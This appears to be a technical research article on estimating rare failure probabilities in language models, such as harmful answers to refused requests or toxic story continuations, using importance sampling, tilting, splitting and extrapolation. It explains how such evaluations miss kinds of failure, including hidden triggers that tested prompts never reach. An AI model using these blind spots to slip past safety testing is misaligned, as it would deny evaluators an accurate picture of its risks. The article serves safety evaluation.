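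Another model reworded each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For the request with the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², the riskiest rewording had a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The average over all 26 wordings is therefore at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. Across wordings, this is close to the single-big-jump regime. But the comparison doesn't show whether the failures for any one prompt build up gradually or begin with one token.

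### The failures a proposal leaves out

Suppose a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ can happen in two equally likely ways. The proposal produces the first in half of its texts and the second in one text per million. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly contain only the first kind of failure, so the observed weights will agree and the estimate will be about half the true value. If the second kind appears, its weight is so large that the estimate will be about 1,000 times too high.

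The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, measures how evenly the observed weights are spread. Yang and colleagues point out that it can be high even when a kind of failure missing from the sample makes the true χ² arbitrarily large. Inspecting the sampled failures has the same weakness, since a proposal that favours one route to failure will make that route look like the only one.

Their own method, from September 2026, learns a proposal for each event while penalising departures from the original model. They tested it on 319 events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In most of the events, a particular token appeared somewhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens.

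The reference values for these events are dependable even at probabilities of 10⁻⁹, with relative standard errors of about 1 per cent for the rarest events. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so an ordinary output provides information about the target even if the target never appears. Adding up the target's probability at each step until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all.

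Training each proposal took 38,400 generated texts. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of the estimates then fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average across 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. With training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in the smaller model.

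One token is enough to cause these events, so they are single jumps by construction. The gains were smaller when three tokens had to appear. At best, the method needed 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling if the order was fixed and 196 times fewer if any order counted. With training included, the best gains fell to 35 and 11 times. Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain when any order counted to the need to cover several orderings, the same difficulty as in the example with two kinds of failure.

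One group of their events is much closer to the classical theory. A profanity classifier adds up a weight for each token, and the event occurs if the total passes a threshold. The summands are known exactly, so a sample of these events could show whether they are usually caused by one extreme token or several milder ones.

### Tilting whole texts

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026) applies exponential tilting to complete texts, using a score of the text in place of the sum. It samples from the tilted distribution by repeatedly cutting a text at a random point, regenerating the rest, and accepting or rejecting the change. Combining samples drawn at many tilt strengths recovers the original distribution.

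This also avoids the main problem of the cumulant test. The normalising constants of the tilted distributions are values of the moment generating function, so we obtain it at large tilts without estimating high cumulants. Sudden changes in the tilted mean and variance are also a clear sign of a separate mode. For a Gaussian score, the mean increases steadily with the tilt t and the variance stays at 1. For the Gaussian with a rare jump of 10, the two modes have equal weight at t = 1.4, where the variance reaches 26, and the mean rises by about 8 within half a unit of t.

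In the experiment, a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, continued one prompt for 100 tokens. Each continuation was scored by its log-probability and by a readability index that estimates the education needed to understand a text. Tilting and direct sampling each used about 400 million tokens per score. Both scores had strongly non-Gaussian distributions, which the paper attributes to correlations between successive tokens.

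The rare texts partly explain this. Among those with extreme readability scores, the paper found a group to which the model assigned fairly high probability. Many were repetition loops, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. If each of 50 repetitions has a 95 per cent chance of following the last, the whole run is only about 13 times less likely than its beginning. The extreme score therefore depends mainly on whether the text enters a loop, rather than on many small, separate contributions from tokens. As a result, these texts look like a separate mode.

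Doubling the length of the simulation changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the paper treats them as probably right to an order of magnitude. It also discarded results at tilts where the simulation had not converged. That is sensible for estimating probabilities, but separate modes can also cause poor convergence, so the discarded results may contain evidence of them. If no chain enters a mode, the tilted mean and variance will not show that the mode exists.

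### Splitting with the original model

Splitting devotes more of the sampling to promising partial texts. Parulekar and Liu introduced a version that works in activation space, and in October 2026 Liu and colleagues introduced weighted ensembles, a version for generated text. The weighted-ensemble method starts many texts with equal weights and sorts them into groups at regular checkpoints. It then copies texts in sparse groups and drops texts from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the texts that fail. It is unbiased for any choice of groups, and the original model generates all the text.

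The main comparison concerned the probability that a model with 33 million parameters would continue a story with toxic text. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That corresponds to only 13 toxic stories, so the reference itself has a relative standard error of about 28 per cent.

With 14,336 samples per run, the best version gave a mean of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ between runs. Its variance was a modest 2.2 times lower than that of direct sampling, but it returned zero in only about 3 per cent of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would return zero in 84 per cent. Two proposal-based methods had standard deviations of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling.

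The gain from splitting is some evidence about the regime. Splitting helps when some partial texts are much more likely to fail than others and the groups separate them. If failure depends on a single unpredictable token, all partial texts are equally likely to fail until that token appears, so copying them doesn't help. Liu and colleagues got their best results by grouping texts by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity score later. Random groups did worse than direct sampling, so for this prompt the early activations were somewhat predictive of a toxic ending. A small gain is harder to interpret because either abrupt failures or badly chosen groups could cause it.

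Because splitting uses the original model throughout, we can reuse its samples if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability for another prompt from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting estimates that used activations were within about 2 per cent of the new value. The proposal-based estimates were around 60 per cent too low, because the proposals concentrated on the original kind of failure and undersampled the texts that the lower threshold added.

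### A straight line between two models

It takes less compute to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate. In a 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri interpolate between a model and a less safe variant by taking a weighted average of their logits. Setting the weight α to 1 gives the original model, and setting it to 0 gives the variant. They measure the failure rate at intermediate values of α, fit a straight line to its logarithm where the rate is below 50 per cent, and extend the line to α = 1.

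The straight line is an empirical finding, but it would follow if one token decided the outcome. For a choice between two tokens, averaging the logits makes the log-odds exactly linear in α, and at low rates the log-odds are almost equal to the log-probability.

A collective deviation would give a curve. Suppose failure means that a Gaussian score exceeds a threshold, and that the interpolation moves the score's mean steadily away from the threshold. When the mean is one and two standard deviations away, the failure rates are 16 and 2.3 per cent. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ at six standard deviations, about 10,000 times the true value. Testing the logarithms of the measured rates for curvature could help distinguish the two cases, although the visible part of the curve may be too short to show it.

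Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused in all 100 attempts. Some of these requests succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts, and the others never did. The method's estimates separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many attempts. The method also beat importance sampling, though that baseline used the unsafe variant directly as its proposal, without the tuning in the April study.

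The evaluation mainly measured how well the method ranked the requests. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the ranking would not change, so a good score does not show that the probabilities are accurate. A request with no success in 100,000 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the linear relation may break down in other settings. Extrapolating from it would miss a kind of failure that becomes important only close to the original model.

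### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts instead of models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and then examine how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. The 99th percentile indicates the largest probability to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile the largest among 10,000.

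One tail assumption, taken from extreme-value theory, is that the negative logarithm of the largest probability falls as a power of the number of prompts. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 10,000 has 10⁻³, the exponent halves with each hundredfold increase, so the riskiest of a million should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3 per cent.

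Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* checked such forecasts against larger sets of prompts than those used for the fit. It estimated some of the probabilities by sampling many answers to each prompt and counting the harmful ones. In other cases, as *Estimating Tail Risks* notes, it used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead, which leaves out other ways of giving a harmful answer.

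*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* replaces that substitute with importance-sampling estimates. It used 30 per cent of its 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest. However, the split was random, so nearly every original request had reworded versions in both groups, and predicting the risk of requests on new topics would be a harder test.

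These forecasts describe how risk varies between prompts. If the riskiest prompt accounts for most of the total, the risk across prompts resembles a single big jump, whatever happens within each answer. The extrapolation also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. A hidden trigger that appears in none of the tested prompts has no effect on the fitted curve.

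### When no sample reaches the failure

If N independent samples from the original model contain no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. This bound requires no assumption about the tail, but with a million samples it can be no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

An importance-sampling estimate of zero gives no comparable bound, because the proposal may almost never produce the relevant texts. Drawing half of the complete texts from the original model limits every weight to at most 2, so a kind of failure that never appears among N sampled texts has a probability below about 6/N. *Estimating Tail Risks* instead mixes the two models token by token, which is a much weaker safeguard. With equal shares, the limit on the weight doubles at every token and reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 tokens.

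A high unbiased estimate of a tail probability is fairly good evidence of danger, but a low one is weak evidence of safety. Because the estimate cannot be negative, it exceeds ten times the true probability at most one time in ten. No such limit applies to underestimates, and an estimator can be far too low in almost every run if rare, enormous values raise its average to the true probability.

A curve that fits the observed data can't make up for cases the sampler missed, since Tsirelson's process is close to Gaussian at small and large distances but not in between. A more useful check is to run several samplers that search in different ways, such as splitting and two unrelated proposals. If their estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of them is missing a kind of failure. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the samplers may be missing the same kind.
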